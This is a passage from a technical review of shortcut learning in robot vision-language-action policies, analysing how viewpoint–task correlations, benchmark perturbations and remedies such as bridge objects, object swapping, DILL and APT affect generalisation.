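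Xing and colleagues analyse this with a mixture of two equally large sub-datasets. Each example has a task-relevant factor u, such as the object's position, and a task-irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint. The two are independent within each sub-dataset. Entropy, H, measures how uncertain a factor is, in bits. A factor with n equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ n. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that knowing one factor provides about the other. To get a measure from 0 to 1, the researchers normalise it:

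2 · I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Their first result, Proposition 3.1, covers sub-datasets that share no viewpoints and no positions. Seeing the viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset an example came from, which is worth exactly one bit, and nothing more, since the factors are independent within each sub-dataset. The pooled entropy of each factor is its average entropy in the two sub-datasets, plus the same one bit. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, the normalised mutual information is therefore

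4 / (C + 4)

The table gives this for sub-datasets with equally likely values of both factors.

| Viewpoints and positions in each sub-dataset | C | Mutual information | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1.00 |
| 2 of each | 4 bits | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| 4 of each | 8 bits | 1 bit | 0.33 |
| 16 of each | 16 bits | 1 bit | 0.20 |

More diversity within each sub-dataset lowers the normalised mutual information, but the mutual information itself stays at one bit. The policy can infer the object's exact position from the viewpoint when each sub-dataset contains only one position. When each contains four, the viewpoint only narrows eight positions to four, and the policy has to use the object's appearance in the image to choose among them, which encourages it to learn the core feature. But the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset with certainty, however many values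 each laboratory records, and only overlap between the sub-datasets can remove that correlation.

### The effect of overlap

Proposition 3.2 covers sub-datasets that share some values. For each factor in each sub-dataset, take the share of examples whose value also occurs in the other sub-dataset. The sum of these four shares, here called S, runs from 0 to 4. According to the proposition, the normalised mutual information is at most

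1 − C / (C + 4 − S)

Suppose the left camera films a tissue bag and the right camera films a snack bag, which gives a normalised value of 1. Each laboratory then adds demonstrations with a third object, a piece of paper, until they make up half of its total. C is now 2 bits and S is 1, so the bound is 0.6. The true value is 0.4, because the mutual information has fallen from 1 bit to 0.5. For the bags, the camera and the object can still be predicted perfectly from each other, but seeing the paper doesn't help predict the camera.

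The proposition can fail when shared values are more common in one sub-dataset than in the other. Suppose both laboratories use the same two viewpoints and the same two positions. In laboratory A, 90% of the demonstrations are filmed from the left and 90% have the object near the robot, independently of the viewpoint. In laboratory B, both percentages are 10%, again independently. Every value is shared, so S is 4 and the bound is 0. But in the pooled data, 41% of the demonstrations combine left with near, 41% combine right with far, and the other two combinations make up 9% each. The viewpoint predicts the position correctly 82% of the time, and the true normalised mutual information is about 0.32.

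The error is in a step of the proof that assumes a shared value of one factor carries no information about the other. That is true if each shared value is equally common in both sub-datasets, and the rest of the proof holds with this extra assumption. This matters for data collection because a few demonstrations from the other laboratory's viewpoint create overlap but can leave most of the correlation in place, as the few mismatched birds in Waterbirds do.

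### The distance between sub-datasets

The distance between sub-datasets also matters, as Xing and colleagues show with a linear model. If the model's weights start at zero and it minimises squared error, the first gradient for each factor's weight is proportional to that factor's covariance with the correct action. Suppose the correct action equals the object's position, which is −0.1 in one sub-dataset and +0.1 in the other, while the viewpoint is −1 in the first and +1 in the second. The first step then changes the viewpoint's weight ten times as much as the position's. Because the viewpoint predicts the correct action in every training example, later steps keep the same ratio, and the viewpoint contributes 99% of the trained model's output.

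This is a case of availability, since the viewpoint is the easier feature to use only because it varies on a larger scale. Measurements in *Why VLAs are so viewpoint brittle?*, a forum post, suggest that viewpoints are also very available to real VLAs. The author compared the features that four image encoders produced before and after the objects or the camera moved. Moving the camera changed the features 1.3 to 1.9 times as much as moving the objects. For the SigLIP encoder, the average distance between the original and new features was 0.46 after moving the objects, 0.61 after moving the camera and 0.63 after moving both.

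These ratios depend on how far the author moved each one. The comparison also matches patches at the same place in the two pictures, and moving the camera shifts nearly everything to a different patch. The large distances show that the features change a lot, but a later part of the network might still be able to correct for the shift.

### Varying the data in simulation

Xing and colleagues tested their analysis in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. They used ten tasks in which the robot must put a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ only in where the bowl starts, such as in a drawer or on a shelf, and each instruction includes that place. They removed a second bowl from the scenes so that only one object could be the target, and made 200 demonstrations of each task.

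They then divided the tasks into two sub-datasets with different ranges of camera angle. To test a policy, they showed it the starting positions of one sub-dataset, viewed from the camera angles of the other. A policy that relied on the viewpoint would move to where the bowl usually was in demonstrations filmed from that angle.

Besides success, the researchers recorded a "degree of shortcut learning", which is the average score people gave the trials after watching a video of each one. A trial scored 1 if the robot clearly did the task associated with the viewpoint, and 0 if it attempted the right task, even unsuccessfully. Unclear cases, such as reaching for a point between the two places, scored 0.5.

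The researchers trained two models from scratch: Diffusion Policy, which has no language input, and MiniVLA, a VLA with fewer than a billion parameters. They also fine-tuned π₀, which its developers had already trained on large robot datasets. In all three, widening each sub-dataset's range of viewpoints reduced reliance on the viewpoint, and so did moving the two ranges closer together. With enough variation or a small enough distance, success rose from zero. The shortcut weakened before the policies learned to do the task reliably. Pretraining did not prevent π₀ from learning a shortcut in the new data.

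Adding starting positions did not reduce the shortcut in Diffusion Policy. The researchers attribute this to the model's lack of language input, which is plausible because an instruction such as "the bowl in the top drawer" gives the position in a form that is easier to use than pixels. But Diffusion Policy also differs from the other models in design and pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language.

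The researchers also chose the camera ranges to find the point where each policy's behaviour changed, and used different settings for different models. The results therefore show that diversity and disparity can determine whether a policy learns the shortcut, but they don't show how often real datasets would cause a policy to learn it, or which model is the most resistant.

### When more viewpoints make the policy worse

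In one of these experiments, the researchers gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint, which increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten. MiniVLA's success rate on new combinations fell to zero, even though the test positions and viewpoints were the same as before.

This happens because giving each task its own viewpoint increases the mutual information between viewpoint and task. If each of the two original viewpoints covered five tasks, knowing the viewpoint provided one bit of information about the task, and the normalised value was 0.46. With a separate viewpoint for each of the ten tasks, it provides all 3.32 bits needed to identify the task, and the normalised value is 1. Variation helps only if it is independent of the task, so the second dataset's viewpoints don't help even though there are five times as many of them.

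### The bridge object on a real arm

Xing and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot arm and two cameras. In their training data, the instruction to put a tissue bag on a plate appeared only with the left camera's view, and the instruction to put a snack bag there appeared only with the right's. Both bags were on the table in every demonstration, so the robot could not rely on picking up the only object in view. They fine-tuned π₀ on 20 demonstrations from each camera, then swapped the cameras and gave the robot the same instructions.

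They tried two remedies. The first added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, as a "bridge" between the sub-datasets. The second used ZeroNVS, a model that generates new views of a scene from a single picture, to produce an image from the other camera's position for every training image.

| Training data | Degree of shortcut learning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each bag from one camera | 0.60 | 0.20 |
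| With a third object from both cameras | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

With the bridge object, the policy always attempted the right task, so its remaining failures came from carrying out the movement, not from choosing the bag. The two scores therefore distinguish choosing the wrong task from lacking the skill to do the right one.

Even with the bridge, no demonstration showed the robot handling the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. A policy could therefore have fitted all the training data with the rule "take the third object if the instruction names it, and otherwise follow the camera". The policy apparently learned the simpler rule of always following the instruction. Simplicity bias favoured the core feature here because the bridge had made the shortcut rule more complicated. This might not happen if the instructions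 were harder to tell apart, or if the bridge made up only a tiny part of the data.

The researchers ran only ten trials per condition, so with two swapped combinations the success rates probably represent 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20. A rise from 4 to 15 is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 15 and 11 easily could be. The bridge added demonstrations as well as overlap. A control with the same number of extra demonstrations from one camera would have shown how much of the gain came from the overlap.

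The degree of shortcut learning also depends on people's judgements, and the researchers don't mention hiding from the scorers which policy they were watching. The success rate is less vulnerable to bias from this, and it changed in the same direction.

### Swapping objects in recorded images

Recording a bridge is impossible if the original laboratory has moved or lost its equipment. Xing and colleagues therefore also tried to break the correlation by editing existing images:

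1. A segmentation model cuts the target objects out of the recordings to build a library.
2. For each image, the researchers erase the target object and fill in the background.
3. They paste in an object from another scene at the same position.
4. They put the original object back somewhere else in the image as a distractor.

On the real arm, the researchers used two sets of demonstrations. One showed a banana being put on a plate, filmed from the left with a yellow tablecloth. The other showed a watermelon being put on a plate, filmed from the right without the tablecloth. Only one of the fruits was on the table in each demonstration, but both were there in the tests. In SIMPLER, the researchers fine-tuned π₀ on 242 successful runs from the two simulated set-ups.

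| Training images | Degree of shortcut learning, SIMPLER | Degree of shortcut learning, real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| With swapped objects | 0.68 | 0.25 |

These results show less about success than the bridge experiment does, because the researchers measured shortcut behaviour in SIMPLER rather than the success rate. They explain that it is difficult to cut out and fill in parts of the images precisely across such varied scenes. A swap also changes the picture but not the recorded movement, so the robot may learn to grasp a watermelon as if it were a banana.

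The experiment also does not show which part of the edit helped. With one object on the table, a policy can succeed in every demonstration by picking up whatever is there, without using the instruction. The distractor removes that option, and might have reduced the shortcut even if the researchers had not swapped objects between scenes.

### Instructions that add no information

Training does little to make a policy use the instruction if the image already determines the task. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) measured how much the image reveals about the instruction by training a classifier to predict it from one randomly chosen camera frame. The classifier was left with very little uncertainty in LIBERO, but much more in a pick-and-place dataset that the researchers designed.

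*LangForce* (2026) compared a vision-language-action (VLA) model with a version that never received instructions. Both were trained on data from a simulated humanoid robot and tested on 24 tabletop tasks. The ordinary version succeeded 47.8% of the time and the one without instructions 44.6%. The paper presents this as evidence that such models often learn to act from the image alone. The instructions were hardly needed in these scenes, but the ordinary version might still have followed an instruction that conflicted with the scene, which only a test with conflicting instructions could show.

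*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) uses such tests, with instructions for tasks other than the one the scene suggests. It describes the problem with Bayes' rule. For an image o, an instruction l and an action a,

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)

The first factor on the right is how likely the action is given the image alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits the action. Suppose 98% of the demonstrations in one kitchen involve a can and 2% involve a spoon. Given the image alone, the can action is 49 times as likely as the spoon action, so the spoon action becomes the more likely one only if the instruction fits it more than 49 times as well as the can action. A policy that understood the instruction perfectly would easily meet this threshold. But if the right action could nearly always be predicted from the image alone in training, the policy had few examples from which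 to learn the second factor.

These three papers support the claim that policies can choose a task based on the scene, but they do not repeat the experiments on diversity and fragmentation. They also point to recording several tasks in the same scene, so that a policy needs the instruction to identify the task. This differs from varying the camera, which makes the viewpoint a less reliable cue.

### Collecting and generating better data

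Xing and colleagues recommend holding constant the factors that are unimportant or hard to vary, and systematically varying the rest. They note that the developers of the RT-X models used only 11 heavily filtered sub-datasets from the pool, and that newer policies such as π₀.₅ and Gemini Robotics rely mostly on other, more controlled data. These choices fit Xing and colleagues' account but are weak evidence for it, because the developers also changed the models and the amount and quality of the data.

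Keeping a factor constant in the training data can also cause failures. A policy trained with one camera position cannot use that position as a cue to the task, but it may fail when the camera moves, because its training data did not include the new view.

Recent work generates much of the variation by computer. *SkillWeaver* (2026) starts from LIBERO scenes and changes the size, position and identity of objects, the lighting, the camera position and the robot's starting pose. It also replaces the walls, tables and floors, using one collection of surroundings for all the tasks, because separate backgrounds for each task would recreate the problem that MiniVLA had with ten viewpoints. It also creates new tasks by changing which objects an instruction refers to, so that a familiar scene no longer implies one task.

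Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* that simply mixing synthetic images with real ones can corrupt what the policy learns, because the mixture often gains visual variety but loses accurate information. For instance, a generated view might show the object slightly away from where the recorded movement grasps it. Xing and colleagues list such artefacts and the computation required as obstacles to editing the whole pool, and they tested their own edits only on small datasets.

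Another approach leaves the training data and the policy unchanged. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, run the policy on the original image and on a copy that hides the relevant object, then compare the probabilities of each action. Suppose the robot should pick up a spoon. When the spoon is visible, the policy gives a probability of 0.3 to reaching for it and 0.7 to reaching for a can. When the spoon is hidden, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The can is the more likely choice in both images, but showing the spoon triples the probability of reaching for it, so a rule that favours actions that become more likely when the object is visible would choose the spoon. The method needs a reliable way to find the relevant object, and it can help only if the policy still responds to that object.

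## How much of robot policies' failure in new scenes do spurious features explain?

Xing and colleagues' experiments do not show how often spurious features explain the failures of existing policies. Several benchmark studies evaluated policies trained by other teams, changing one test condition at a time. These studies found large drops in performance, but most did not test whether a spurious feature caused them.

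### Moved objects

Three of these benchmarks extend LIBERO, which has four suites of ten tasks. The Spatial tasks vary where a bowl starts, the Object tasks vary which grocery item the robot must fetch, the Goal tasks vary what it must do, and most of the Long tasks have several steps. Developers usually fine-tune a policy on demonstrations of these tasks and test it on the same tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions.

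LIBERO-PRO makes larger changes to the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested π₀, π₀.₅ and OpenVLA, an open VLA pretrained on Open X-Embodiment. They report that policies scoring above 90% on the standard tasks nearly always failed when the objects were in new positions or the task was slightly different. The one clear exception was π₀.₅, which succeeded 38% of the time on the Goal suite with moved objects, where OpenVLA and π₀ scored 0%.

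When the researchers moved an object farther and farther from its original position, the success rates of OpenVLA and π₀ fell to zero beyond 0.2 simulator units, while π₀.₅ still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4. The arm tended to reach for where the object had been in the demonstrations. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm grasped at the empty space, and when they put a can of soup there instead, it picked up the soup. The paper describes these mistakes in individual runs and gives no count of how often each occurred.

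### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives each model's success rate on the standard tasks, followed by the percentage points it lost under each change. "Layout" covers added objects and moved targets. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA fine-tuned with an improved method.

| Model | Standard | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
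|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 75.4 | 72.4 | 49.7 | 72.1 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 44.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.4 | 59.9 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 4.7 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 78.5 | 51.6 | 22.1 | 27.1 | 2.8 | 43.9 | 23.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 97.6% | 39.7 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 21.3 | 24.4 |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 78.4 | 87.6 | 33.2 | 14.6 | 15.7 | 14.8 | 23.8 |
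| π₀-fast | 85.5% | 19.1 | 60.7 | 22.2 | 12.5 | 17.8 | 9.7 | 15.2 |
| Nora | 87.9% | 83.9 | 46.8 | 20.9 | 56.9 | 37.4 | 70.3 | 24.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 78.8 | 48.9 | 34.9 | 49.7 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 39.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 90.9 | 44.9 | 23.4 | 36.1 | 15.2 | 69.9 | 60.9 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 39.2 | 60.8 | 17.4 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 23.7 | 21.0 |
| Mean | 90.6% | 62.1 | 60.1 | 25.3 | 29.6 | 23.1 | 39.8 | 29.7 |

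The columns do not show which factors matter most in general, because the changes differ in size. A camera change could double the camera's distance from the scene or move it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, while a background change only replaced the textures of walls, tables and floors.

How often a policy fails in a new scene also depends on the robot's cameras. The camera test moved only the camera that watches the scene, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell about twice as much without its wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, three models using the wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs.

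The LIBERO-Plus benchmark contains 10,030 test tasks, selected from 14,000 by removing those that all or nearly all models could solve. The paper also tests OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes. If, for example, one change leaves 80% of the successes and another leaves 70%, the two together would leave 56% if their effects were independent. The pairs consistently caused more failures than independence predicts, so the failures can't be divided into separate shares for the camera, the lighting and so on that add up to the total.

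### Changes to the robot's state and commands

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also disturbed the robot's measurements of its own position and the commands sent to its motors. They ran seven policies under 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths, for a total of 93,800 runs. Success rates fell from 79–97% on the standard tasks to 40–63% under these changes. On average, the policies kept 55% of their standard success rate under visual changes, 56% under changed instructions, 54% under errors in the robot's measured position, 61% under disturbed motor commands and 74% under changes to the physical scene.

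The comparison with standard runs is hard to trust. Even the mildest version of every change lowered π₀.₅'s success rate from 97% to 76% or less. JPEG compression at quality 90, which is barely visible, lowered it to 74.5%. Adding one irrelevant object lowered it to 75.5%, but adding five lowered it only to 93.0%. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from another difference between the standard and changed runs, which the paper does not identify.

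Comparing mild and strong versions of the same change avoids this problem. π₀.₅'s success rate fell from 68.5% to 31.5% as the camera moved further, and from 65.0% to 0.5% as motion blur increased. It also fell from 72.5% to 35.0% as the delay in executing commands increased from one step to five. A late command does not change the input the policy receives at that moment, so a spurious feature is not the direct cause of that drop in success.

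### What a drop in success can show

A policy that fails when the camera moves is sensitive to the camera's position, but it did not necessarily use the viewpoint as a cue to the task. If the camera never moved in training, the viewpoint could not have been such a cue.

A policy that fails when the camera moves may have learned a subtle spurious feature. With a fixed camera, an object's position in the image predicts where the arm should go. Moving the camera changes that relation, though the object's position relative to the gripper would still be a good guide. Alternatively, the new image may be so unfamiliar that the network extracts little useful information from it.

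As with Chuang and colleagues' false histories, the direction of the mistakes could separate these two explanations. If the policy relies on positions in the picture, the arm should miss in the direction that the camera's movement implies. LIBERO-Plus records only whether each run succeeded, so its average loss of 62 points under camera changes is consistent with both explanations.

A small loss can be more informative than a large one. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 4.7 points when the background textures changed, so it can't have depended much on the original textures. Changing the textures is close to a randomisation test, although a policy might still use other properties of the room.

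Small losses from rewording are harder to interpret, because a policy can keep its score either by understanding the new wording or by ignoring the instruction. Fei and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA-OFT uses the instruction by giving it a blank one. Its success hardly changed on the Object suite and fell substantially only on the Long suite.

### Instructions that conflict with the scene

Fei and colleagues then told the policies to fetch a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the runs they examined, the robot fetched the object it had fetched in training. This is a conflict test between the scene and the instruction. The failure shows that the words have too little influence on what the robot does (weak language grounding) and that the policy uses the scene as a spurious feature.

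*LIBERO-PRO* describes a similar result, in which meaningless instructions such as "xxx" produced nearly the same movement as the original instruction. The paper's introduction describes severe sensitivity to paraphrased instructions, but its results describe apparent stability.

Fei and colleagues' conclusion that almost all the models ignore their instructions is too strong. When Chen and colleagues added a single irrelevant clause to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 92.5% to 0.5% and AVA-VLA's from 95.0% to 1.5%. The other five policies kept roughly 60% to 73% of their standard success. A policy that ignored the instruction would not have been affected, so the text must influence OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA, even if the influence has little to do with its meaning.

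### Camera views that conflict with the task

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated Xing and colleagues' viewpoint test in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. In this test, each of two groups of tasks has its own range of camera angles. Kim, Kim and colleagues added a view midway between the two ranges. The table compares an ordinary vision-language-action model (VLA), the same model with more varied training images, and their own method, DILL.

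| Test | Ordinary VLA | With varied images | DILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, usual views | 68% | 82% | 66% |
| Success, a new view midway between the two ranges | 22% | 10% | 62% |
| Success, views swapped | 0% | 2% | 58% |
| Degree of shortcut learning, views swapped | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The swapped test used familiar views and tasks, and only their pairing was new. The ordinary VLA usually did a task from the group paired with that view in training, so most of its failures came from the changed correlation. The midway view was not associated with either group, yet success still fell by 46 points, so an unfamiliar view can cause many failures even when it doesn't suggest a particular wrong task. Some of those failures may still have come from a shortcut, because a policy that relies on the view has to choose a group even when the view is ambiguous.

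Kim and colleagues also ran a conflict test on a real robot arm. In the training demonstrations, the robot had to choose a red target whenever the camera was on the left and a blue one whenever it was on the right. With the camera positions swapped, the ordinary VLA followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and acted on the target of the other colour in 47.2%. In about two thirds of its failures, therefore, it chose the colour that had been paired with that viewpoint in training. The remaining failures had other causes.

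This result comes closest to measuring how much of a policy's failure a spurious feature explains. But the researchers had made the correlation perfect, so the two-thirds figure can't be applied to policies trained on ordinary data.

### Sorting the failures by cause

| What happens | Best-supported cause | Evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot does the task that usually goes with the camera view | Changed correlation | Swapped views in simulation and on a real arm | How common such strong correlations are in real training data |
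| Success falls with a moved camera, blur or noise | Unfamiliar input | The loss occurs even when the change does not favour another task | Whether the arm misses in a predictable direction |
| The arm reaches for an object's old position | Memorised trajectory | Moved, removed and replaced objects | How often this happens |
| Success falls with a new starting pose | Unfamiliar robot state, perhaps followed by compounding error | Training on varied images helps little | Whether the policy is replaying a memorised trajectory |
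| The robot fetches its usual object when told to fetch another | Weak language grounding, with the scene as a spurious feature | Changed instructions in an unchanged scene | Whether it happens after training on more varied tasks |
| Success falls when commands arrive late | Slow control | The delay occurs after the policy has chosen its action | How much of the loss comes from compounding error |

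A policy that replays a memorised trajectory also relies on a spurious feature, by the broad definition used here. The scene as a whole predicts the robot's movement in training because the objects' positions hardly vary, and that relation breaks when someone moves the objects. The core feature would be an object's visible position. If these cases count, spurious features explain much more of the failure on LIBERO-PRO than if only cues such as the viewpoint count.

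Compounding error has the weakest evidence in the table. It could make any of the other failures worse, but none of these benchmarks measures when the first mistake occurs. Researchers could move the arm back onto a demonstrated path after its first mistake and see whether it then finishes the task. If it usually did, compounding error would explain much of the loss.

### Remedies that help with some failures

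A remedy that reduces one failure much more than another can show that the two have different causes. Fei and colleagues trained the all-suites version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs, in which they varied the camera, lighting, backgrounds, image noise, wording and irrelevant objects, but not the robot's starting pose. On the 10,030 tasks, success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

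The camera result shows that wider training coverage can remove most of this weakness. But the new training angles differed from the test angles by only five degrees, so the result is only weak evidence about distant viewpoints. We also don't know whether varying the starting poses would have helped as much.

DILL uses a different approach:

1. The researchers alter short robot videos by changing the view, background, camera properties or image quality.
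2. One network learns to represent different alterations of the same video alike. A second learns to represent different videos with the same alteration alike. A further penalty discourages the two representations from containing the same information.
3. The policy learns to predict the first network's representation of the next few frames. Another penalty discourages its representation of the current image from containing what the second network captures.
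4. The policy chooses its actions from that prediction and its representation of the current image.

On LIBERO-Plus, DILL averaged 69.1% across changes of camera, lighting, background and noise. The same underlying model trained on the same varied images averaged 38.2%, so the images alone do not explain the improvement. But we cannot tell from this result whether the visual changes had misled the earlier policy or were merely unfamiliar to it, because teaching a policy to disregard the view should help in both cases.

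DILL succeeded 81.6% of the time on the standard tasks, but only 21.4% from new starting poses and 2.9% with reworded instructions. OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded 38.7% of the time from new starting poses and 70.5% with reworded instructions. Two quite different remedies improved robustness to camera changes, but the policy still often failed from new starting poses. This suggests that reliance on visual appearance is not the main cause of the starting-pose failures.

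The 2.9% score also differs from the language failures in LIBERO-Plus, because DILL seems to depend on the instruction but to cope only with familiar wording. If it ignored its instructions, rewording them would hardly have affected its score. Kim and colleagues attribute the low score to poor generalisation to new instructions and say that their method does not address spurious cues in wording, layout or starting states.

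### Training the action network first

Many recent VLAs combine a pretrained vision-language model with an "action expert", a separate network that produces the movements. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *APT* that starting the action expert from random weights encourages it to rely on the image, because each demonstration contains many images but only one instruction. They think the random start also damages the pretrained model's representations when the two networks train together. They first train the action expert on images and movements without language, then add the instructions and train the whole policy.

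They tested it on two parts of LIBERO-PRO. One moved the objects but kept the instruction, while the other kept the scene but changed the instruction to name a different object. The table lists success rates in the order Spatial, Object, Goal, Long.

| Policy | Objects moved | Different object named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| π₀ | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
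| π₀.₅ | 20%, 17%, 38%, 8% | 1%, 1%, 0%, 1% |
| LangForce | 11%, 10%, 4%, 2% | 48%, 10%, 11%, 15% |
| APT, with the language model also trained | 62%, 24%, 10%, 12% | 62%, 17%, 20%, 12% |

π₀.₅ averaged 21% when the objects moved but only 1% when the instruction named a different object. LangForce, a method that strengthens the link between instructions and actions, had the opposite pattern, with averages of 7% and 21%. Finding a moved object and following a new instruction therefore seem to be partly separate problems. APT improved on both averages, with 27% and 28%, but it still failed in most runs. On the Goal suite with moved objects, it did worse than π₀.₅, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to collisions with obstacles when it was following the instruction correctly.

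In another simulated benchmark, adding the first stage of training to the same policy design raised success from 88% to 98% with familiar objects and from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar ones. How well a policy follows instructions therefore depends on the order in which its parts learn as well as on correlations in the data.

### Results on real robots

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned π₀.₅ and APT on 30 real demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to pick a named object from among several and put it in a named container. Each row of the table adds another unfamiliar element.

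| What was unfamiliar | π₀.₅ | APT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Objects | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Objects and containers | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Objects, containers and surroundings | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

For π₀.₅, unfamiliar objects lowered success from 90% to 55%, while adding new surroundings lowered it only from 45% to 40%. With so few trials, the true effect of the surroundings could be considerably larger or zero, but most of the measured loss came from unfamiliar objects and the words for them. In a more cluttered version of the task, π₀.₅ often confused objects of similar colour, such as an eggplant and grapes. It may have used colour as a shortcut, but confirming this would require a conflict test with unusually coloured objects.

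The 27 successes out of 30 also show that π₀.₅ can use an instruction to choose between visible objects. It followed reworded instructions about familiar objects nearly as well as the original ones. But when one instruction combined two tasks, it usually kept doing the first, for example by putting all the objects in the storage box.

### Fine-tuning on one small benchmark

π₀.₅'s near-zero scores with newly named objects on LIBERO-PRO may therefore reflect its fine-tuning more than a general inability to follow instructions. LIBERO has only 40 tasks, and the objects hardly move within each task, so a policy can do well in training by memorising the movement for each scene. Broader pretraining did not prevent this. The real-robot tasks differ from LIBERO in many other ways, so testing the explanation would require fine-tuning the same policy on LIBERO scenes with several tasks and varied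 object positions.

The variants of LIBERO also share one simulator and mostly the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent benchmarks. Chen and colleagues gave every policy the same limit of 220 steps per run. They note that tests are still needed with each policy's own settings, with other robots and on real equipment.

Visual changes can also make policies fail on real robots. On three tasks with a real arm, Kim and colleagues' ordinary VLA succeeded in 84.1% of trials without visual changes, 48.3% when they changed the view, background, lighting or image noise, and 64.0% with moving backgrounds, shadows or clutter in front of the camera. DILL succeeded in 88.9%, 83.8% and 82.0% of trials under the same conditions. The trials measured only success, so they do not show how much of the ordinary policy's loss came from spurious features and how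 much from unfamiliar images.
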